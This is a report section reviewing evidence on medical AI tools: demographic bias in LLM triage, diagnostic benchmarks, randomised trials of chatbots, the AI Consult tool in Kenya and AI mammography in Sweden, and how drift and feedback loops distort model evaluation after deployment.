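Omar, Soffer and colleagues, in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, designed a study much better suited to detecting differences between groups. In the version published in April 2025, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 social or demographic descriptions of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs.

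*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients described as having a high income than for those with low or middle incomes. All nine models showed these patterns.

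The summary reports no support in clinical reasoning or guidelines for the differences, though some could be clinically reasonable. A homeless patient may have nowhere safe to recover, so a doctor might keep them in hospital longer. Depression is more common in some groups than in others, which could justify asking about it more often. But a sixfold increase is hard to explain this way when the medical facts are identical. The imaging result is even harder to justify, because a higher income doesn't make a scan more useful.

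The labels may exaggerate the effect. Doctors tend to record details that matter to the case, so mentioning a patient's sexual orientation in a note about an injured ankle may suggest that it is relevant. People who ask a chatbot about an injured ankle probably wouldn't mention their sexual orientation. A ratio also doesn't show how many patients the difference affects, since increases from 1% to 7% and from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold.

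Omar's team found differences where Ramaswamy's didn't, partly because it used more cases. Ramaswamy's race and sex comparison for under-triage relied on 14 cases. The studies also measured different things, and a model could recommend the same urgency for two patients while suggesting a scan for only one. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health may have safeguards against bias that the earlier models lacked, which is possible but untested.

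Researchers from the same group have since applied the method to stomach and bowel complaints (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*) and to dizziness. Repeating the original 1,000 cases on late-2026 models would show whether the differences have persisted.

### High scores on simulated cases

Language models have also done well on difficult written cases. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

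In the test described in the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the system or physician starts with limited information about one of 304 cases and decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to give a diagnosis. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the case file and supplies findings on request.

This score is compatible with ChatGPT Health's failures, partly because the gatekeeper can provide any examination or test result the system requests, whereas ChatGPT Health received one message and couldn't request more information. This difference can't be the whole explanation, though, because ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 13 of 16 responses even when it had the measurements.

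The tasks also differed, because Microsoft's test scores whether the model names the right disease, while triage requires judging how soon the patient needs care. In several of the ketoacidosis responses, ChatGPT Health correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Those answers would have counted as correct on a diagnostic test. A set of famously difficult cases also includes few people with an ordinary sore throat, so it gives little information about how often a model alarms people unnecessarily.

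Finally, ChatGPT Health was running a smaller model that answered once, whereas MAI-DxO coordinates powerful language models through a process that Microsoft designed with physicians. The preprint reports that this process raised the accuracy of various models by an average of 11 percentage points.

The comparison also depends on the resources physicians can use. The 2025 preprint described MAI-DxO as four times as accurate as experienced physicians, but it was 2.3 times as accurate in the published study, where physicians had reference materials.

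Models can also do well on records of real patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study in Science, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and decisions about care, including on real emergency department cases. For those records, medical staff had already asked the questions, taken the measurements and written down the results.

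EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's simulation did not establish any effect on patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned. Members of the public provide much less reliable information than a gatekeeper with the full case file. In a randomised trial that Ranji describes, chatbots' accuracy dropped sharply when ordinary people supplied the details.

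## Randomised trials: better process measures without better patient outcomes

Tests based on written cases leave out the person who describes the symptoms and decides what to do with the advice. A randomised trial can include that person, but what it can show about health still depends on what the researchers measure.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama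 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and they did worse at identifying a relevant condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

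The transcripts show where the information was lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The figure in the second column is about 26 percentage points lower than in the first, largely because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never supplied the rest. The models also made mistakes. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

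An even larger loss, at least 34 points, came after the model had named a relevant condition, because participants often left it out of their answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were correct, so participants were barely better at picking the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

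Medical exam questions and simulated patients would not have predicted this. Some models scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of their users got the scenario right. When language models played the patients in place of the human participants, they named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

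The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were not ill, so the trial measured their decisions rather than their health. A real patient might try harder to give a full account, or might be too frightened to give one.

### AI Consult and the errors reviewers found

Software for clinicians avoids part of this problem, because a trained person examines the patient and enters the details. Penda Health uses one such tool, AI Consult, in its primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. It runs GPT-4o in the background of the electronic record. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for about three years and see patients without a doctor. When a clinician finishes a section of the notes, the software shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

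In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits (the figure in the abstract; the two groups add up to 39,579). A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI presented the project as an early template for using language models safely and effectively to support clinicians.

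The study was not independent. Ten of its 18 authors worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI. OpenAI also paid for the study and chose the physicians who rated the notes.

The paper reports one treatment error avoided for every 13.9 visits. Given the 13% reduction, this implies that reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from a diagnostic-quality centre in San Francisco, warns that such high baseline rates and a non-standard way of measuring errors may have inflated the benefit. Two reviewers who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error, but random disagreement of this kind would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

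A more serious problem is that the reviewers saw only the notes, which the tool was prompting clinicians to improve. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without. If clinicians in both groups asked the same questions but those with AI Consult wrote down more of the answers, they would appear to have made fewer errors. When OpenAI's own models rated the notes, the reduction in treatment errors was 19% to 22%, larger than when physicians rated them. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people work towards it.

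Penda worked to lower the rate of unresolved red alerts. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved nearly as often as clinicians in the other group, whose alerts the software recorded but didn't show. Managers then coached clinicians and sent each of them their own rate, ranked against their colleagues'. The rate among clinicians with the tool fell to 20% of visits, compared with 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards.

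Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients seen with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those seen without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### The cluster-randomised trial

PATH (2025), a global health non-profit, then sponsored a trial to measure patient outcomes. It hoped AI Consult would reduce missed diagnoses and spare patients unnecessary repeat visits. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the ordinary record system. The trial was cluster-randomised because all of a clinician's patients went into the same group.

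The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and independent family physicians judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group.

Three of the authors worked for Penda, and two of them, Korom and Kiptinness, held Penda stock options. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial, which the Gates Foundation funded.

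Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which means 23% lower odds of failure with the tool. The adjusted figure comes from a model that allows each clinic and each clinician a different starting level of risk:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{failure})}{1-P(\text{failure})} = \alpha + \beta T_j + u_j + v_k$$

T is 1 if clinician j has the tool and 0 otherwise, u is the effect of clinician j, and v is the effect of clinic k. The adjusted odds ratio is e^β.

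The adjustment matters because the split of patients between the two groups differed greatly by clinic. The Pipeline clinic contributed 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the AI Consult group, while Zimmerman contributed 401 and 1,088. If clinics like Zimmerman have more treatment failures for other reasons, the raw totals will make the tool look worse than it is. Such an imbalance can even reverse the direction of the apparent effect.

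| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Outcomes with the tool are better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of the patients who had it went to the riskier clinic. Differences between individual clinicians can have the same effect, particularly when a few of them see many patients. The adjusted estimate is therefore the better one, but the change in direction after adjustment also shows how much the result depends on how the 103 clinicians were divided between the groups.

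The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08. The best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large harm is therefore unlikely, but the benefit could be worthwhile, trivial or absent. Among press accounts, Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a non-significant 23% decrease in treatment failures, while the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) gave the raw failure rates, 2.2% and 2.0%.

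Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. The usual formula for the total number of patients a trial needs, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level, is

$$N = \frac{15.7\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two groups. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.54%, a trial would need about 26,000 patients, or 39,000 after the 50% increase the researchers allowed for clustering. Smaller effects and rarer events require more. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author and PATH's chief AI officer, told Michigan Public that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

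### Better notes, similar prescribing

The independent physicians also reviewed 2,000 visits for quality. Clinicians with AI Consult had higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), a comprehensive note (1.68) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). All three differences were highly statistically significant.

The improvement did not carry over to the decisions the researchers checked. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% of those seen with AI Consult received antibiotics, compared with 79% of those seen without it. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition. Clinicians without the tool classified slightly more patients as at risk of diabetes, possibly because the tool led clinicians who had it to record some such patients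 as diabetic instead.

Small numbers explain part of the contrast. The fever comparison included 315 people, and the odds ratio for correct antibiotic use could be anywhere from 0.48 to 1.55, so the trial may have missed a real improvement. The notes may also overstate the change in care, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into them. However, a fall in antibiotic spending suggests that the tool changed some prescriptions. Spending fell by about 15 US cents per patient, compared with a cost of 4 cents for running the model.

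The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision about how far to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Even perfect adherence might not have changed the main outcome much. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre statement that many primary care patients' conditions get better on their own. Other benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that a yellow alert had prompted her to listen to the heart of a baby she thought had a cold, which led to the discovery of a heart defect. If she had sent the child home, the mistake might not have shown within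 two weeks.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In a Swedish trial of mammography screening, what the tool did was more closely linked to what happened to patients. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomised 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. Swedish public bodies and cancer charities funded the trial.

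Some of the counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
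| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the confidence interval for the ratio, 0.65 to 1.18, is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial met its aim of showing that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. It did not show a reduction, although ecancer reported that the software "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

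Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily good. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and treating them means unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Detecting such a cancer is called overdiagnosis. It raises both the detection rate and sensitivity, which in this trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the radiologists in the control group had found 65 more harmless tumours, their sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 77.9% without helping anyone.

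Finding more harmless tumours doesn't lower the rate of interval cancers, because these cancers are usually found through symptoms. The rate falls only if screening catches cancers that would otherwise have surfaced before the next appointment. *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes* calls this rate one of the most important surrogate indicators of whether a screening programme works, and *Considerations for Evaluating the Introduction of New Cancer Screening Technology* examines how researchers have used it alongside the number of cancers found at screening.

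The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers, which is encouraging. The other 65 extra cancers could be ones that would have appeared after the two years, ones that would never have appeared, or partly a chance difference between the groups. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish these explanations, because fewer cancers should turn up next time if the software is finding them earlier.

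An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers real benefit more likely than overdiagnosis because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 against 48) or of aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). The panel's interpretation is plausible, but small invasive tumours can also be slow-growing. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that no analysis of the trial directly measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

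A clear fall in interval cancers would have been hard to demonstrate. According to *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*, a review of earlier mammograms showed that radiologists had overlooked about 35% of these cancers and that the other 65% had not been visible. If software can find only the overlooked cancers, a 12% fall would be about a third of the possible improvement. By the formula above, a trial would need more than a million women to detect a fall of that size reliably.

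### When a process measure can replace an outcome

Given these numbers, researchers will often have to rely on process measures. Statisticians express the ideal stand-in as a condition on the outcome Y, the process measure S and the use of the tool T:

$$P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S)$$

If a process measure is to stand in for a patient outcome, then once we know a patient's score on that measure, knowing whether the clinician had the tool should tell us nothing more about how the patient fared. Testing this requires a trial that records both the process measure and the outcome, but we can often see why it might not hold.

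In Kenya, the quality of notes probably doesn't reflect the quality of care equally well with and without the tool. A thorough note is weaker evidence of a thorough examination if the clinician wrote it after several prompts from the tool, so two visits with equally good notes may not have involved equally good care. Observing visits or checking which drugs the pharmacy handed out would give a measure that the tool can't improve just by improving the paperwork.

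A tool can also improve a process measure without much benefit to patients if it changes the process mainly in those for whom it matters little. In a trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, colonoscopy software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gains were concentrated in growths smaller than 10 mm, which are less likely than large ones to become cancerous. The trial did not measure cancer, and this increase may prevent fewer cases than an equal increase from finding large adenomas.

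Mammography comes closer to meeting the condition. Earlier detection has an established link to fewer deaths, the software was trained to find the disease the programme screens for, and the trial measured interval cancers as well as detections. In sepsis, the children's emergency departments gave antibiotics slightly sooner after adopting their alert. Faster treatment is plausibly linked to better survival, but the benefit depends on the treated children actually having sepsis.

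A proxy for patient benefit also omits a tool's drawbacks, such as longer visits. In Penda's 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. If that difference had persisted, each clinician would have seen fewer patients in a day, but the later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

Patient-reported outcomes can also mislead. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients given inappropriate drugs later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Some patients may have gone elsewhere for an antibiotic that the first clinician had rightly refused. A tool that reduced unnecessary prescriptions could therefore make more patients seem dissatisfied with their treatment.

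A trial can measure outcomes with fewer patients if it enrols people at higher risk. The Kenyan researchers excluded people who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, which left mostly patients who would recover anyway. If the failure rate had been 10% instead of 2%, a trial could have detected the same 23% relative reduction with about 7,000 patients instead of 39,000. The result would apply only to higher-risk patients, but they are also the ones a missed diagnosis is most likely to harm.

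### Why trials seldom test equity

A trial that is too small to measure a tool's overall effect is far too small to compare the effect between groups. Suppose the estimate of the overall effect has variance σ², and one group makes up a share q of the patients. If the two groups are otherwise similar, the difference between their effects has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{q} + \frac{\sigma^2}{1-q} = \frac{\sigma^2}{q(1-q)}$$

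A trial needs four times as many patients to detect a difference in treatment effect between two equal groups as it does to detect an overall effect of the same size, because the estimate of the difference has four times the variance. If one group makes up a tenth of the patients, the trial needs about 11 times as many.

Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the effect of AI Consult varied by age group (children or adults), time of visit or type of condition. But even when comparing two groups of equal size, they could estimate the ratio of the groups' odds ratios only to within a factor of about two in either direction. The trial included 136 people over 55, among whom we would expect about three treatment failures in total.

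The Swedish trial recorded 175 interval cancers, so a minority making up a tenth of the women would have had about 17, which would make their outcomes hard to compare with those of other women. The researchers also did not collect information on race or ethnicity.

Pooling several trials would help if they recorded the same traits and outcomes. Researchers can also compare process measures between groups, since correct diagnoses and missed alerts are much more common than deaths. But a process measure may not be an equally good stand-in for patient outcomes in every group. A correct diagnosis of high blood pressure does less for a patient who can't afford the tablets, so equal rates of diagnosis could still leave poorer patients with worse health.

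## Theory and observation of change after deployment: drift and models that alter their own data

Trials follow a tool for a few months or years, but hospitals may keep using it for much longer. Even if nobody alters the model, its measured performance can change if the hospital starts to see different patients, if staff change how they treat patients or record their care, or if the model itself leads doctors to give or withhold treatment. Changes in patients, practice or recording are usually called drift, and the model's effect on its own data is called feedback.

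### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses were getting too many of them. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute this to a change in the patients, saying that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model, which had learned the old relationship, raised false alarms. A co-author chaired the committee that decided to switch off the alerts.

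Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the same Epic model in four health systems, including Michigan. They used a threshold of 6 and allowed one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
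| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left a smaller and sicker group of patients. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share would still have risen to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day were extra work for staff. The study is good evidence of this heavier workload, but only indirect evidence that the model became less accurate, because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but even a correct alert could set off a routine designed for bacterial sepsis in a patient with a virus.

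Drift can also build up slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, about 11 of whom would have sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it would have among the earlier patients.

*Validation of a predictive model for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury* (2023) reports that the model remained accurate through the Delta and Omicron waves of COVID-19. An index of its calibration error, on which 0 is perfect, rose from 0.02 early in the pandemic to 0.12 with Omicron. The rise was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval for Omicron ran from 0.04 to 0.47, so the model's calibration may have become noticeably worse.

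Performance can also change when the patients stay the same. Finlayson and colleagues note that payment rules favouring sepsis over other causes of death led to a measurable rise in recorded sepsis. If the newly recorded cases were mild, a model judged against billing codes would appear to miss more sepsis. Changes to the standard sets of tests and drugs that doctors order together can also alter a model's output, as can software updates that redefine its inputs.

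### A tool that looks worse because it worked

Feedback can make performance appear to fall even if the patients, their records and the model are all unchanged. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 patients for their risk of an event such as kidney failure. It flags 100, whose risk is 40%, and doesn't flag the other 900, whose risk is 5%. Doctors then start treating everyone it flags, and the treatment halves their risk.

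| | Before doctors act on flags | After |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Events among the 900 not flagged | 45 | 45 |
| All events | 85 | 65 |
| PPV | 40/100 = 40% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Sensitivity | 40/85 = 47% | 20/65 = 31% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The tool has prevented the event in 20 people, but every measure of its accuracy in the table has fallen. It also seems to overestimate risk, because it predicted 40 events among the flagged patients and only 20 occurred. A hospital that looked only at the right-hand column might withdraw the tool.

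A poor tool would produce the same counts if the flagged patients had a 20% risk all along and nobody treated them. To tell the two cases apart, the hospital needs to know what would have happened without treatment, which the records of treated patients don't show.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. In one set of simulations, the model's true accuracy stayed constant while its alerts led to more treatment. When the probability of treatment had risen by 0.16, the observed sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40%, and the observed PPV by about 65%. The share of unflagged patients who stayed well was unaffected, as in the example, where it is 95% in both columns. This holds as long as the model influences care only through its flags.

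### A harmful tool that looks accurate

The reverse can happen when doctors use a poor prognosis as a reason to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. To spare patients unnecessary side effects, a hospital decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to the patients who benefit most from it.

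In a hypothetical example of the effect on the AUROC, there are 500 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy raises six-month survival in the fast-growing group from 20% to 40%.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 300 | 300 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 200 | 100 |
| All survivors | 500 | 400 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

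The new policy causes 100 more deaths, and the model now ranks patients better because its use has widened the gap between the groups. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, because acting on the forecast helps to make it true. In their own numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

Their proof covers a deliberately simple case in which the treatment, the outcome and the feature that the model uses each have two possible values. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted value is above a threshold that separates the two feature groups. The mix of patients doesn't change. If doctors then treat the group with the better prognosis and the treatment helps both groups, the AUROC cannot fall. Whether patients gain or lose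 depends on whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one.

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients expected to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients expected to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

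The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the 1,000-patient example in the last. The model's accuracy on past data doesn't appear in the table, so even excellent external validation can't show which outcome to expect.

Checking calibration would have revealed a problem in both examples. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated in use only if, for each kind of patient, either the treatment hasn't changed or the change makes no difference to the outcome. If 20% of patients survive where the model predicted 40%, a hospital can tell that something has changed, but drift could also cause that gap.

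In most hospitals, doctors were already treating some patients and not others before a model arrived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that case to later work, so their result shows that accuracy can mislead but not how often it does. They also suggest that their result could help explain low accuracy in validations such as the 2021 Michigan one, where successful treatment might have made the sepsis model look worse. That seems unlikely to explain much of the Michigan result. The model flagged 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709. For its true sensitivity to have been 60% instead of 33%, its alerts would have had to prevent about 1,700 more cases, twice as many as it flagged.

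### Retraining on altered records

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites simulations in which retrained sepsis models did better than unchanged ones during events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. But retraining can undo the tool's benefit if the tool's use has altered the data.

Suppose the hospital in the 1,000-patient example flags anyone with a predicted risk above 30%, and retrains the tool on records from after treatment began. The new version estimates the 100 high-risk patients' risk at 20%, so it flags none of them. Doctors stop treating them, and the number of events returns to 85. The next retrained version estimates their risk at 40% again, and the cycle repeats.

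*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated how predictive models can alter their own data, using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The researchers varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the treatment worked, and held the models' sensitivity at 90% in the first two scenarios.

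| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% |
| The hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a mortality model | Specificity of the mortality model was 8% to 15% lower |
| The hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The second scenario matters for hospitals that buy many tools. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the records no longer show how dangerous the early signs of kidney injury are without treatment. A team building a mortality model from those records may not know that the kidney-injury model affected the data. The ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions about adherence and treatment, and a hospital rarely knows either in advance. The study covers only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care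 data.

Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. The 2025 review cites a study in which retraining a model on its full data history was more robust to feedback than updating it with recent data alone, plausibly because the full history includes patients from before the model came into use. But drift makes the oldest records the least relevant, so a hospital facing both drift and feedback has to give up some protection against one to deal with the other.

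Theorists have asked whether a model that influences outcomes eventually stabilises when it is repeatedly retrained. Earlier results showed that it does, under certain mathematical conditions, if its influence is weak. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that it can also stabilise when its influence is strong, provided some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model and the training is suitably normalised or regularised.

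A risk score can be stable and still be a poor guide to treatment. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, it could settle at about 30%. That score would accurately predict the patient's outcome, but it would lead to milder treatment than the 50% untreated risk calls for.

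### Different treatment after the same flag

Feedback can also mislead a subgroup audit. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients like those in the first example. Doctors treat every flagged patient in group A but only half in group B, perhaps because patients in B find it harder to return for an appointment. Group A then has 20 events among its flagged patients, and group B has 30.

| | Group A | Group B |
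|---|---|---|
| PPV | 20% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 20/65 = 31% | 30/75 = 40% |

The tool seems to work better for group B, even though its warnings were equally accurate for both groups and B had ten more events. An auditor trying to equalise sensitivity might then lower the threshold for group A, whose patients were already getting more help. If the hospital instead retrained the tool with group membership as an input, the new version would underestimate untreated risk in both groups, especially in group A.

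When a model's prediction leads doctors to withhold care, retraining on the outcomes biases the model against the patients who didn't receive it. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model that a hospital uses to allocate ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts 0% survival for these patients. By then ECMO may have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital has no records that could show this.

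Treatment can also differ between groups before any model is in use. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. The model was meant to identify patients who could safely stay at home, where those with asthma would not have received the treatment that kept their risk low.

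### Holding patients out, recording treatment and estimating effects

One way to keep a record of untreated risk is to withhold the score from a random set of patients and retrain only on them. Doctors treat these patients as they would have without the tool. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that patients whose doctors saw a score and decided not to treat should not be used instead, because those doctors probably had reasons, such as signs that the patient was healthier than the score suggested.

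Holding patients out can harm them. If the hospital in the first example held out 200 of its 1,000 patients, about 20 of them would be high-risk, and 8 of those 20 would have the event instead of 4. Those 8 events would be the hospital's only evidence about untreated risk in the high-risk group, and the 95% confidence interval for that risk would run from about 19% to 64%. A larger held-out group would give a more precise estimate but harm more people.

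Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total loss from the best compromise grows no faster than the number of patients to the power of two-thirds. At that rate, eight times as many patients would mean about four times the total loss, or half the loss per patient. The loss per patient from a lasting error in the score does not shrink in this way. They therefore argue that it can be unethical not to hold patients out. This argument is stronger for a national score than for one small hospital.

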